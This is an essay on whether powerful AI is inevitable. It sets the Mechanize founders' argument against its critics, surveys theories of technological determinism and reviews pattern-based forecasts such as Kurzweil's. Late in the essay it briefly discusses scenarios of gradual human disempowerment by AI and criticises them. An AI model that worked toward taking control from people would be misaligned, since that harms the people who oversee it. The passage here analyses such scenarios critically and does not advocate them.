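# Is powerful AI inevitable? The argument from a long-running pattern of technological progress, and how it differs from technological determinism

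## What is meant by calling powerful AI inevitable

Powerful AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Much of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI), and definitions vary slightly between authors. Several companies are trying to build it. Some of the people who work on it, invest in it or fear it call it inevitable, meaning that it will arrive whatever governments, firms or voters decide. Critics reply that people are still deciding whether it will. The two sides often have different events in mind, which makes the dispute hard for outsiders to follow.

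### The Mechanize essay

The plainest recent statement of the claim is *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of an automation company. They argue that humanity will end up with roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone now chooses. They say that physical constraints limit what can work, economic incentives push people toward what is profitable, and these forces have "to a first approximation" already fixed the course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to the captain of a ship, as people like to do. In this comparison, a ban is a barrier that slows the stream but does not keep it from reaching the valley floor.

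The three had announced their company, Mechanize, six months earlier. In their launch statement, *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they aimed to automate the entire economy. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI systems can learn to do ordinary jobs. Its founders hope to enter the market for human labor, and they estimate that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Fortune reported that all three came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading and that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. They therefore have a background in forecasting AI and a commercial interest in automation.

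Barnett and colleagues' four-step argument begins with the tech tree, the ordering of technologies by which ones must exist before people can make others. For example, nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. They say that people discover this ordering rather than design it. The ordering shows what an inventor needs first, but not whether or when anybody will develop a given technology. Barnett and colleagues therefore add that inventions tend to appear soon after their prerequisites do, citing independent inventors who came up with the same device and similarities between Aztec and Spanish society. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Luke Drago accepts the dependencies but rejects the rest of the argument. He writes that nobody needs bigger arrows to make bigger shields, so people at any given level of technology can choose what to work on next.

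Barnett and colleagues grant that societies have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power, but they attribute this to the availability of substitutes. A country that gives up reactors, for example, can burn coal. When a technology offers its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, they expect every attempt to forgo it to fail, though a government may manage to delay it or regulate its use. Drago points out that this claim is narrower than their opening thesis, which is about technology in general. It covers only technologies with a decisive advantage, so their argument about AI depends largely on whether AI is one of them.

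The third step is meant to show that it is. Barnett and colleagues reason that because a machine can in principle perform any task, AI could raise output in nearly every part of the economy, and a country that declined it would soon fall far behind. They then consider whether people might build only tools that help workers, and never agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole jobs by themselves. In their example, a cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in each room, while a thousand robots that clean by themselves can clean a thousand rooms without any workers. They think the same holds for virtually every job, so they expect agents to prevail in the long run, however useful tools are in the meantime.

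Finally, they argue that full automation would be good because it would bring material abundance and medical cures that could lengthen billions of lives. The case for inevitability doesn't depend on this claim, since a reader could accept the other three and still dread the outcome. But it matters for their conclusion that the only choice left is whether to hasten the change or wait for someone else to bring it about.

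### Invention, adoption and consequences

Anyone who calls AI inevitable owes the listener an account of what is coming, by what date, and in the face of whose resistance.

Barnett and colleagues move between predictions about invention, adoption and consequences. When they write that somebody will create agents able to replace workers, they are predicting an invention. Full automation of the economy is a prediction about adoption, since employers would have to buy the agents, governments would have to permit them and customers would have to tolerate them. The promised cures and abundance are consequences, which depend on what people do with the machines and how they share the proceeds. Someone could believe the prediction about invention and doubt the others. A laboratory could build powerful AI and never release it, or a country could use it everywhere with results that nobody foresaw.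 Full automation also requires more than powerful AI, because it includes physical work such as cleaning, which people might still do after powerful AI exists.

Drago separates invention from adoption when he considers the defence that every useful technology eventually spreads. A technology can spread only if somebody has invented it. If the Romans had never made their concrete, he says, nobody would know that modern concrete lacked anything.

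Much of the writing against inevitability is about whether people must adopt AI and doesn't address whether it will be invented. One example is *Is AI Dominance Inevitable* (2024) by Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston. He disputes the message that firms, universities, hospitals and armies must take up AI or lose out, and that anyone who resists is as hopeless as the hand weavers who fought the mechanical loom. For business, he cites a July 2024 report in *The Economist* that AI had so far had almost no economic impact, though that finding is now old for such a fast-moving subject. In universities, he sees AI displacing the written essay, one of the best means teachers have of developing critical thought, and asks what would justify giving it up. He expects a lot from AI in the study of proteins, but recalls that it failed badly at predicting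 which Covid cases would turn severe. He finds the argument for inevitability most persuasive in national defence, where rivals are already building autonomous weapons, but worries that it leads governments to neglect arms control. He recommends adopting AI piecemeal.

His best example is the smartphone. For about fifteen years people treated smartphones and social media as a fact of life. Then evidence of harm to teenagers emerged, school districts across the United States banned phones, and some adults went back to flip phones. Smartphones still existed, but who used them and where had changed.

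Eisikovits and the founders of Mechanize could therefore both be right about a great deal. Somebody might build an agent that can do a teacher's whole job, and schools might refuse to employ it. The two sides disagree about what happens to those who refuse. Barnett and his fellow founders think that firms which decline automation will struggle until they give in, and that nations which decline it will no longer be able to compete. A school that bans phones faces no such disadvantage, or at least none that a competitor can exploit. Whether refusing AI would put an institution at a disadvantage, as refusing the loom would have done to a mill, depends on the field, and may differ between hospitals and armies.

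Ethan Zuckerman, who teaches public policy, has also argued that a world of ubiquitous AI is not inevitable. UMass Amherst (2025) summarises his case as one about the environmental and equity problems of heavy investment in AI infrastructure. His objection, too, is to wide adoption, and it does not settle what engineers will be able to build.

One can accept that the invention and adoption of powerful AI are inevitable and still dispute that its consequences are. One argument, which owes much to Marx, starts from the premise that people have to produce in order to live. Over the long run better methods of production displace worse ones, so automation will come sooner or later, barring a catastrophe that returns humanity to the Stone Age. But that process doesn't determine who owns the machines, how fast employers bring them in, or whether the gains go to shareholders or to the people whose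 work has disappeared. On this view most people do lack control over their future, but because of unequal ownership rather than the tech tree. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, takes a similar position without relying on that theory. It argues that wide use of AI is already a fact, and that what AI comes to mean will depend on the uses people design for it.

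### By when, and against what resistance

Barnett and colleagues give no date for full automation. They distinguish a short run, in which AI assists workers, from a long run, in which it replaces them. They accept that barriers can delay a technology, and they want to speed this one up, so by their own account people can change the timing. They treat only the eventual arrival of full automation as fixed. That is consistent with a delay of two years or two centuries, though for anyone alive now, a two-century delay would be hard to tell from prevention.

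A claim without a date is also difficult to test. If a technology has not appeared, defenders of the claim can say that not enough time has passed. Barnett and colleagues say something like this about human cloning, arguing that a single generation is too short a trial. Drago calls their position unfalsifiable partly for this reason. Adding a deadline would make the claim testable, but also much more likely to be wrong.

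Anyone who calls powerful AI inevitable also needs to specify whose resistance would fail to stop it. An engineer who resigns will probably change very little, since her employer can hire another. If one company stops, its competitors can continue. One government might do more, and an agreement among all the leading governments more still. The remark that a nation without AI would fall behind explains why a single country would be reluctant to abstain while the others carried on. It does not by itself show that they could not abstain together, because an agreement that bound all of them would remove the pressure for as long as it held. To rule that out, Barnett and colleagues have to rely on their broader reading of history, in which attempts to forgo technologies of this kind fail.

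People who don't say what resistance they are assuming can seem to contradict themselves. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in a post that "superintelligence is arriving", by which he meant self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. In the same post, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*, he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. The two statements are consistent if he was forecasting what happens on what he called the "default path" and reminding the companies that they could leave it. Such a forecast can be confident and urgent without claiming inevitability, because it is conditional on nobody changing course.

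### Certain, or only likely

The word "inevitable" also leaves unclear how sure the speaker means to be. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), who study politics at Georgetown University, sort participants in the debate by how sure they are. They define AGI loosely, as AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. They call people "transformationalists" if they think continued work on AI will profoundly change society, which is a view about AI's consequences as well as its invention, and they divide transformationalists into two groups.

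Strong transformationalists regard the change as certain. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote about a coming "singularity", a point after which machine intelligence would make human affairs unlike anything familiar. He thought one could be surer of the singularity than of the technical route to it. Ten years later he named three mechanisms that would bring it about: steadily accelerating technology, an "intelligence explosion" driven by superintelligent machines, and people's desire for competitive advantage. He expected people to do whatever it took to get there first, because the first to arrive would gain so much. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has gone further and called the singularity humanity's destiny. Fisher and Severini also place Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the strong camp because he described the coming future as "unstoppable" in a 2021 essay.

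Their example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 set out two conditions for a comparable transformation. Current trends in technology have to continue, and superintelligence has to be technically feasible. Bostrom thought that both would probably hold but that neither was guaranteed. The more uncertain conditions a prediction depends on, the less certain it is. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first condition a 90 percent chance of holding, and the second a 90 percent chance if the first holds. The chance of both is 81 percent, which is high enough to plan around but leaves about one chance in five that at least one condition fails.

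Fisher and Severini divide skeptics in the same way. Weak skeptics accept that long-range technology forecasting is worth attempting but dispute the rate of growth or the model behind it. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts. A strong skeptic can accept that powerful AI may come, but objects to people claiming to know whether it will.

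The founders of Mechanize are hard to place in this scheme. They word their conclusion as the strong camp would, but their whole thesis is true only to a first approximation. At the decisive point, Barnett and colleagues write that agents will "likely" be far more competitive than tools, and infer from this that the creation of agents is inevitable. An argument with "likely" among its premises cannot by itself make its conclusion certain. According to Fisher and Severini, members of the strong camp must be absolutely sure that non-biological intelligence is feasible and that people could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over very long periods, and that technology will go on growing exponentially.

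### Two claims under one word

An event can be almost certain and still depend on people's choices. The bakeries of Paris will almost certainly open tomorrow, although every baker in the city could choose to stay home. Calling a technology "inevitable" can therefore mean either that people will almost certainly choose to build it or that it will arrive whatever they choose.

The trajectory claim is that technology follows one course and that no choice open to people could change where it leads. On this view, technology is like a river in country where all the land slopes to a single valley. Villagers can dam the river for a season or dig it a new bed, but the water will still end up in the valley.

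The pattern claim is that people should expect a technology because it continues a long-running pattern. Similarly, if a town has flooded every spring for as long as anyone remembers, a resident is right to carry her furniture upstairs in March. She doesn't need an opinion on whether a levee would keep the water out.

The stream metaphor in the Mechanize essay expresses the trajectory claim almost exactly, including the idea that barriers only cause delay. But Barnett and colleagues support it partly with a record of inventions that appeared soon after their prerequisites, which is the kind of evidence the pattern claim rests on. Bostrom's first condition, that current trends continue, is the pattern claim with its weak point made explicit, since those trends might not continue.

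## Technological determinism and its several meanings

Critics often describe claims like the stream metaphor in the Mechanize essay as technological determinism. The term covers several related views, and scholars have argued for more than half a century about which ones belong. Most versions draw on one or both of two theses. The autonomy thesis is that technology develops by its own logic, so that people's wishes have little influence on what they invent next. The effects thesis is that technology determines how society changes. Neither thesis implies the other, though many writers hold both and shift between them.

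Someone can accept the autonomy thesis and reject the effects thesis. They might think, for example, that radio was sure to follow once Heinrich Hertz had produced radio waves in his laboratory in the 1880s, but deny that it determined anything about the countries that adopted it. Transmitters worked the same way in the United States and Britain, but in the 1920s Americans built a system of commercial stations funded by advertising, while Britain gave a monopoly to one public broadcaster, the BBC, and funded it with a licence fee.

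The boulevards of Paris suggest the reverse combination, in which technology has powerful effects but people still choose it. In the nineteenth century the French government cut long, straight streets through the city, partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly. Road building did not require this layout, but once the streets existed, they limited what later rebels could do. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed the case in a 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He calls the underlying idea "technological politics", meaning that people can pursue political goals by building things in a certain way.

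### Heilbroner's single avenue

Heilbroner (1967), an economist, examined both theses in *Do Machines Make History?* He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. If mills make societies, Heilbroner reasoned, a theory of history needs to explain why one kind of mill follows another. He believed that technology advances along a single path. A society has to pass through the ages of the hand-mill to reach the steam-mill, and of electricity to reach nuclear power.

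He knew of no empirical studies of the question, so he offered three pieces of evidence that he called only suggestive. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they work along a common frontier. Technology also seems to advance without leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also suspected that many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology would be capable of in twenty-five or even fifty years, which would be hard to do if inventions arrived at random.

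This evidence supports a weaker claim than that technology follows a single avenue. The absence of leaps shows that each step depends on earlier ones, but development could also branch in many directions without leaps. People's willingness to predict technology also doesn't show that their predictions are accurate. Heilbroner gave no count of forecasts that had come true, and he admitted that some past ones were ludicrous.

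Heilbroner was more persuasive about why inventions should come in a sequence at all. People can't build a machine that depends on knowledge nobody has, or one that no workshop can make. Hero of Alexandria designed a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting a piston to fit. Other industries also have to be able to adapt their products to the new machine, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital. Like the tech tree, these constraints explain why some inventions have to wait, but not why anybody must make them. Heilbroner did not claim that anybody must, since his sequence holds only for societies interested in developing and applying productive technology. He ended up defending only "a roughly ordered progression" that deserved further research.

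Heilbroner was cautious about the effects thesis too. A craftsman with a hand-mill could work at home and keep his own hours, while a steam-powered factory needed less skilled workers who came to one place and followed the machinery's schedule. More intricate production also needed more supervision. But the Soviet Union had much the same industrial base as the older capitalist countries and called itself socialist. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He also repeated a warning against crediting the typewriter with bringing women into offices, because Japanese offices employed women while hardly using typewriters. And since engineers design machines to suit the wages and schooling of the available workers, society also shapes machines. He predicted only that the computer age would bring technicians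 and bureaucrats, under either capitalism or socialism.

Heilbroner called this "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James. Scholars still commonly divide determinists into hard and soft. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) quotes a definition in which hard determinists see technology as "the sufficient or necessary condition for social change", while soft determinists see it as a key factor that may help bring about change. Paragas and Lin prefer a continuum from technological determinism to social determinism, the view that society shapes technology.

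The "or" in that definition joins two different claims. If a technology is necessary for a change, the change can't happen without it, but people who have the technology may still avoid the change. If the technology is sufficient, the change follows wherever it arrives. Only sufficiency would leave people without a choice, and it is much harder to show than necessity.

In the last part of his article Heilbroner argued that determinism is a problem of a particular historical period. Manufacturers in France, and then independently in England, introduced interchangeable parts, but the system did not become established in either country because neither the government nor the market gave it enough support. It succeeded in the United States, where it had government backing, wages were high and there were no guild traditions. In his view technical change came to look like an impersonal force only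 after the rise of a market system based on private property, in which market conditions largely determined which improvements spread. Governments that believed in leaving markets alone did little to soften the disruption. Heilbroner expected the problem of determinism to remain until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. On this account technology seems autonomous when the institutions for steering it are weak, a condition people can change by strengthening them.

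### Ellul, Winner and Bimber's three accounts

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law, saw much less room for control. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used *la technique* to mean every method that people have rationally worked out to be as efficient as possible, in administration and propaganda as much as in engineering. A manager still chooses between two methods, but Ellul thought that once somebody has measured which is more efficient, the manager can do little except register the result. Dafoe, summarizing Ellul for 80,000 Hours, says that people in Ellul's account do choose, but under coercion.

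The American political theorist Langdon Winner explored the same idea at length in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, a school that owns a machine for grading multiple-choice tests may begin to teach whatever such tests can measure. He also described "technological drift", in which a society adopts so many interacting technologies that their consequences accumulate in ways nobody chose. Winner later compared people in this condition to sleepwalkers, who can wake up, so the loss of control he described was a habit rather than a law of history.

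*Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) collects thirteen essays on these questions, including a reprint of Heilbroner's article. In another chapter, *Three Faces of Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that scholars used one label for three kinds of argument. Normative accounts, such as Ellul's, hold that people have let efficiency and productivity replace their ethical and political standards, so that nobody judges technology by any other standard. Nomological accounts, from the Greek word for law, hold that the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future course for society, whatever people think or want. Unintended-consequences accounts, in which he included Winner's, hold that technology has effects its makers did not foresee and cannot control.

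Bimber argued that only nomological accounts count as technological determinism. In his view, a theory is deterministic only if it claims that earlier conditions and laws fix what happens regardless of human will, and technological only if it gives technology the decisive causal role. Normative accounts do not qualify because they attribute events to people's values, which are cultural and can change. Unintended-consequences accounts do not qualify because a result can be unintended without being inevitable, and because laws and wars also have unintended results. Bimber concluded that even Marx was not a technological determinist, since he read Marx as finding the driving force of history in human beings and their needs.

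The meaning of the sentence "the car created the suburb" depends on which account of technological determinism the speaker has in mind. On the nomological account, it means that any society with cheap cars will spread out into suburbs, whatever its laws and tastes. A researcher could test this by comparing cities with similar rates of car ownership but different planning rules and fuel taxes. One rich city full of car owners that stayed dense would be strong evidence against it. American history also raises problems for this account. Commuters already lived in suburbs along Boston's streetcar lines before Henry Ford sold his first Model T, so the car was not necessary for suburbs. After 1945, federal mortgage insurance and highway spending made it cheaper to build and commute outside the cities, which makes it doubtful that the car alone was sufficient.

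On the normative account, the sentence is about the values of the people who planned roads. Suppose traffic engineers judged a street only by how many cars it carried and how fast, and ignored whether it was a good place for children or shopkeepers. Suburbs would then have grown because officials had stopped considering what else a street was for. The evidence would be in engineering manuals, budgets and council minutes rather than in comparisons of density. If those records showed that officials weighed other values and approved suburbs because voters wanted gardens, the account would be wrong.

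On the unintended-consequences account, the sentence is a claim about foresight. People bought cars to get into town or out to the countryside, and ended up with a way of living that nobody had planned. To check this, a historian would look at what carmakers, buyers and officials expected at the time. Some of them foresaw the change. Ford wrote in the 1920s that people would solve the problem of the city by leaving it. Even if the suburbs had surprised everyone, that would not show they were unavoidable.

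### How systems age, and how the bicycle got its shape

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, held that society shapes a large technical system while the system is young, and that the system shapes society more and more as it grows. He called this technological momentum. The car had gained such momentum by the middle of the twentieth century, when filling stations, highway departments, road builders and families with mortgages on distant houses all depended on it and had reason to resist a change. Dafoe gives the same example to 80,000 Hours, noting that once a city has spread out, it is hard to give it a dense, walkable centre.

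Hughes developed the idea by studying a German chemical company. During the First World War, BASF built up the plant and trained the engineers to make nitrogen compounds by high-pressure chemistry. To keep these engineers busy after the war, the company used their methods to make methanol and then gasoline from coal. The gasoline cost too much to compete with imported oil. By 1933 the firm, by then part of the combine IG Farben, had invested so much in the process that it made an agreement with the Nazi government to guarantee a market. Chemistry did not require these decisions, but each one made the next harder to refuse because the company had acquired staff, equipment and debts tied to a single purpose.

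Momentum falls well short of inevitability, because Hughes allowed that a large enough shock could deflect even a mature system, as the 1973 oil embargo did to American makers of big cars. His account also implies that a technology that looks unstoppable late in its life may have been open to choice early on. But Dafoe thinks many claims of this kind are probably overstated, including the suggestion that electric cars or wind power could have succeeded much earlier with more investment.

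*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, became a founding text of social constructivism, the school which holds that social groups shape technologies by negotiating over what they are for. Its main example is the bicycle when it was still a young technology. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s was fast and easy to fall off. Athletic young men liked it partly because riding it let them show off their nerve, while many women and older men saw only a dangerous machine. Pinch and Bijker say that these groups were in effect looking at two different objects, each with its own problems, and builders responded with designs that went in several directions.

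The air-filled tire had a similar history. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not see vibration as a problem and laughed at the tire, and other people thought it was ugly. Once riders with air tires began to win races, racers came to see the tire as a way to go faster, and opposition quickly faded. By Pinch and Bijker's count, the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, to settle into its familiar form.

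Pinch and Bijker argue that nobody at the time could have seen the line of improvements that now seems to lead straight to the modern bicycle, because the groups concerned disagreed about what would count as an improvement. On their view, saying that the safety bicycle won because it was the best design explains very little, since those groups were disputing what made a bicycle good.

A determinist can answer that the safety bicycle won in nearly the same form everywhere. The racers who had laughed at air tires changed their minds when they started losing, and the tires' speed did not depend on anyone's interpretation. The study shows convincingly that the bicycle could have developed differently at many points. But a single history can't show whether those alternatives would have led to a different design or eventually to the same one.

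### Dafoe's reply and the question of scale

Dafoe met the constructivist objection as a doctoral student in a leading constructivist department at Cornell. He wanted to explain large patterns in history, such as how Germany and Japan returned to their prewar growth paths within about a decade after the Second World War. He recalled to 80,000 Hours that he was told this was technological determinism, a straw man that no serious scholar defended.

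His reply, *On Technological Determinism* (2015), argues that "determinism" is mostly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss a claim without examining it. He proposes applying it instead to any claim that puts more than the usual emphasis on technology's autonomy or its power to shape society. Determinism in this sense is a matter of degree and much easier to defend than the position Bimber isolated. Bimber and Dafoe can therefore agree about what a theory says but disagree about whether it is determinist.

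Dafoe then argues that constructivists and determinists may each be right under different conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis. A historian who reads one company's letters will find engineers quarrelling and changing their minds, but a plot of vehicles' top speed over three centuries will show a rise. Dafoe grants that constructivists were asking different questions and used interviews and close observation to study them. But he thinks they were wrong to conclude from this close-up work that there was nothing to explain at larger scales.

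Dafoe proposes "military-economic adaptationism" to explain how a large-scale pattern emerges from all those quarrels. The theory is that economic and military competition restricts which combinations of technology and social organisation can last, because rivals who gain an advantage from a new technology eventually put pressure on everyone else. It applies to large scales and long periods, so a country can ignore a useful weapon for generations if its rivals are weak or far away. It predicts almost nothing about the shape of handlebars, which doesn't affect military or economic competition between countries, and so it leaves the bicycle's design for Pinch and Bijker to explain.

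Dafoe presents the theory as one case of a more general one, "sociotechnical selectionism", which can also include constructivist theories. On this view, something always selects among the technologies people try, which might be war, fashion or law depending on the setting. The general theory is hard to disagree with because it rules out very little. The narrower claim, that military and economic rivalry outweighs everything else in the long run, could be wrong. Dafoe's distinction of scale leaves the length of the long run undefined. People are making the main decisions about AI over years, and a theory that holds across centuries may give them little guidance.

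Adaptationism would also fail Bimber's test, because it traces the pressure to rivalry among states and firms, which is a relation between people. The pressure would ease if the rivalry did. It can still be strong, since a country at the mercy of its rivals may have as little freedom in practice as one bound by a law of nature.

### Determinism outside the seminar, and in the debate on AI

Sally Wyatt, who works in science and technology studies, noticed that her colleagues had won the argument against determinism within their field but changed very little outside it. *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism* (2008) points out that employers still cite new technology as the reason for layoffs, and politicians still tell voters to adapt to it. Wyatt argued that because constructivists pride themselves on following what people actually say and do, they should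 study determinism as something people use instead of hoping it will disappear. Dotson (2015) continues this work in a study of "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that people should be free to launch new technologies without asking first, and examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable.

The gap Wyatt described persists in the debate over AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) observes that academic specialists favor social shaping, while almost every influential American who discusses AI treats it as at some level out of control. Its main example is Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who released a video lecture called "AI could wipe out the working class" in October 2025. The article criticizes him for describing AI as an outside force acting on Americans, which leaves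 them nothing to do but adapt and put up guardrails.

But in the same lecture, Sanders insisted that people could prevent the harm. He proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and a national health system that did not depend on having a job. He seems to take the development of AI largely for granted, which brings him close to the autonomy thesis, but he plainly rejects the effects thesis. Calling him a determinist hides the difference between these positions. Technology and Society uses the word even more loosely when it calls warnings about technology in general deterministic because they treat forceful intervention as the only way to limit the danger. If intervention can limit the danger, the outcome is not determined in Bimber's sense.

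Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences applies the term in more detail in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises two 2025 scenarios of gradual disempowerment, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the other by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. In such scenarios, people lose control bit by bit as AI damages or takes over more of the economy, culture and government, without any AI system suddenly seizing power. Jedlička calls both scenarios essentially deterministic because every feedback in them makes matters worse. In both, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he would expect people who were losing their livelihoods to organise, and countries to develop differently.

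This is a fair complaint about what the scenarios leave out, but it doesn't clearly show that anyone believes in determinism. Jedlička quotes Kulveit and colleagues describing "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and incentives are social arrangements that people can alter. Jedlička says he also means determinism as a method of building scenarios that favors technical momentum. A forecaster can leave resistance out of a model to see what would happen without it. Jedlička mentions one model of self-improving AI, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, that openly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Such a model may be useful, but it can't show that disruption would fail, because it excludes disruption from the start.

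Jedlička gives determinism some credit for drawing attention to hard limits, such as the energy that AI systems need. He takes his own view of how people and technology interact from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote in 2016 that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. On this view, people choose twice, first when they invent something and again when they adopt it. Dafoe uses the same metaphor, but he told 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens the door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". His argument applies only after some group has adopted a technology and gained an advantage, so it does not show that competition also forces people to invent the technology.

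## The argument from a long-running pattern

Many people who expect somebody to invent powerful AI rely on the historical record rather than on competition. They point out that technology has advanced in a regular way for a very long time, and they take powerful AI to be the next step. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. A regularity in technology has held for a long time and under varied conditions.
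2. Whatever produced the regularity still operates.
3. Powerful AI is an instance of the regularity.
4. Nothing now in prospect will break it.

So people should expect powerful AI.

The record alone gives this forecast little support. In the town that floods every spring, a resident can forecast floods much better if she knows that melting snow causes them, because she can check the snow on the mountains in February. She also has to be forecasting the right kind of event, since a record of spring floods doesn't help her predict burst water mains. Most of the problems with the argument concern the cause of the pattern and the choice of instances.

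### Coal, computers and evolution

Versions of the argument rely on different patterns. The American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the power people got from coal. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he estimated that this power had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power at the end of that period as at the start. He had no such figures for earlier centuries, so he made assumptions. He wrote that a doubling time of twenty-five years, or perhaps fifty, would do for the eighteenth century. He proposed a law of squares for the longer run, but admitted that any other formula would do as well. He nevertheless called his law as definite and constant as any in mechanics, and expected every American who lived to the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power.

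Five years later, in an essay collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams used the squares to predict when future phases of history would end. He supposed that each phase lasted the square root of the number of years in the one before. The mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is a little over 17, so an electric phase would end in 1917. The square root of that is about 4, so an "ethereal" phase would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

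Fisher and Severini credit Adams with predicting that the rate of progress would become infinite by 2025 at the latest. The date comes from an alternative calculation in which the mechanical phase lasts until 2000 and the next two phases last about 20 and 4.5 years. Adams included it to show that an extra century would make little difference. He also thought that progress might stand still indefinitely after the limit, which is very different from what people now mean by a singularity.

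A worse problem with the square-root rule is that its results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60. Counting in months therefore shortens the electric phase from seventeen years to five, and thought reaches its limit around 1906, before Adams wrote the essay. He may have meant his arithmetic less seriously than later forecasters meant theirs. Burich (1987) argues that historians have misread Adams's mixture of science and history because they failed to work out his paradoxes.

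Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil found the pattern in computing. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that computer hardware had improved along an amazingly steady curve for decades. Largely on that basis, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought progress would then speed up sharply. He reasoned that people can test a change thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine the result without having to try it out on living animals, and that a machine able to run such tests faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

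Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treated computing as one case of a much older pattern. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his figures, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Each technology improved exponentially until its potential was exhausted, then gave way to another. Progress within one technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and levelling off, but the successive S-curves together form a single exponential.

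Kurzweil traced the pattern back through the wheel, the first humans and the first cells. In later work, as Fisher and Severini recount, he extended it back to the chemical structures that formed after the Big Bang. He also projected it forward, estimating that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes him as claiming that the law proves the singularity inevitable, and gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the singularity.

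Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, relied less on curves. In *What Technology Wants* (2010) he compared technology to biological evolution, in which unrelated animals have separately developed eyes and wings. He thought technology also tends toward certain forms and, over the long run, toward more complexity, diversity and sentience. Artificial minds would continue a trend that began long before there were people. But Kelly thought much was still undetermined, and he compared the stages of technology to the stages of a person's life. Every child who lives long enough becomes an adolescent, but upbringing and choice affect what sort of adolescent.

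Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later joined Microsoft to run its AI division, described history in *The Coming Wave* (2023) as a series of waves of general-purpose technologies, meaning those used throughout an economy, such as the steam engine or electricity. These technologies became cheaper and spread almost everywhere, even though rulers and guilds tried to contain them. The pattern he describes is mainly about how technologies spread, while Kurzweil's is about how fast they improve. Suleyman expected AI and synthetic biology to form the next wave.

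### A cause or only a shape

Adams had the shape of a trend and very little to explain it. He wrote that natural forces attract the human mind, as the sun attracts a comet, and left it to physicists to find the formula. If the power people used had doubled every ten years between 1900 and 2000, it would have grown about a thousandfold. World energy use rose roughly tenfold, and even a generous allowance for better engines leaves an enormous gap. Adams would have had some warning if he had asked why coal power was doubling. Part of the increase came from engines that wasted less heat, and no engine can turn more than all of its heat into work, so a threefold or fourfold gain in efficiency can't recur every sixty years.

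Kurzweil did name a cause. He argued that technological progress feeds on itself, because people use the tools from one stage to make the tools of the next. Engineers design new computer chips on existing computers, for instance. People also put more money and effort into computing as it becomes more cost-effective, which improves it further. This mechanism is real and still operates, so Kurzweil's version of the argument is much stronger than Adams's.

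But feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones demand more intelligence and labor. Suppose every improvement makes engineers 10 percent faster, but the next improvement takes 20 percent more work. Each improvement then takes about 9 percent longer than the last, so progress slows despite the feedback. If the next improvement takes only 5 percent more work, progress speeds up. Fisher and Severini describe this as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks. They assume that innovations build on earlier ones whichever side wins, so feedback alone can't determine whether progress speeds up.

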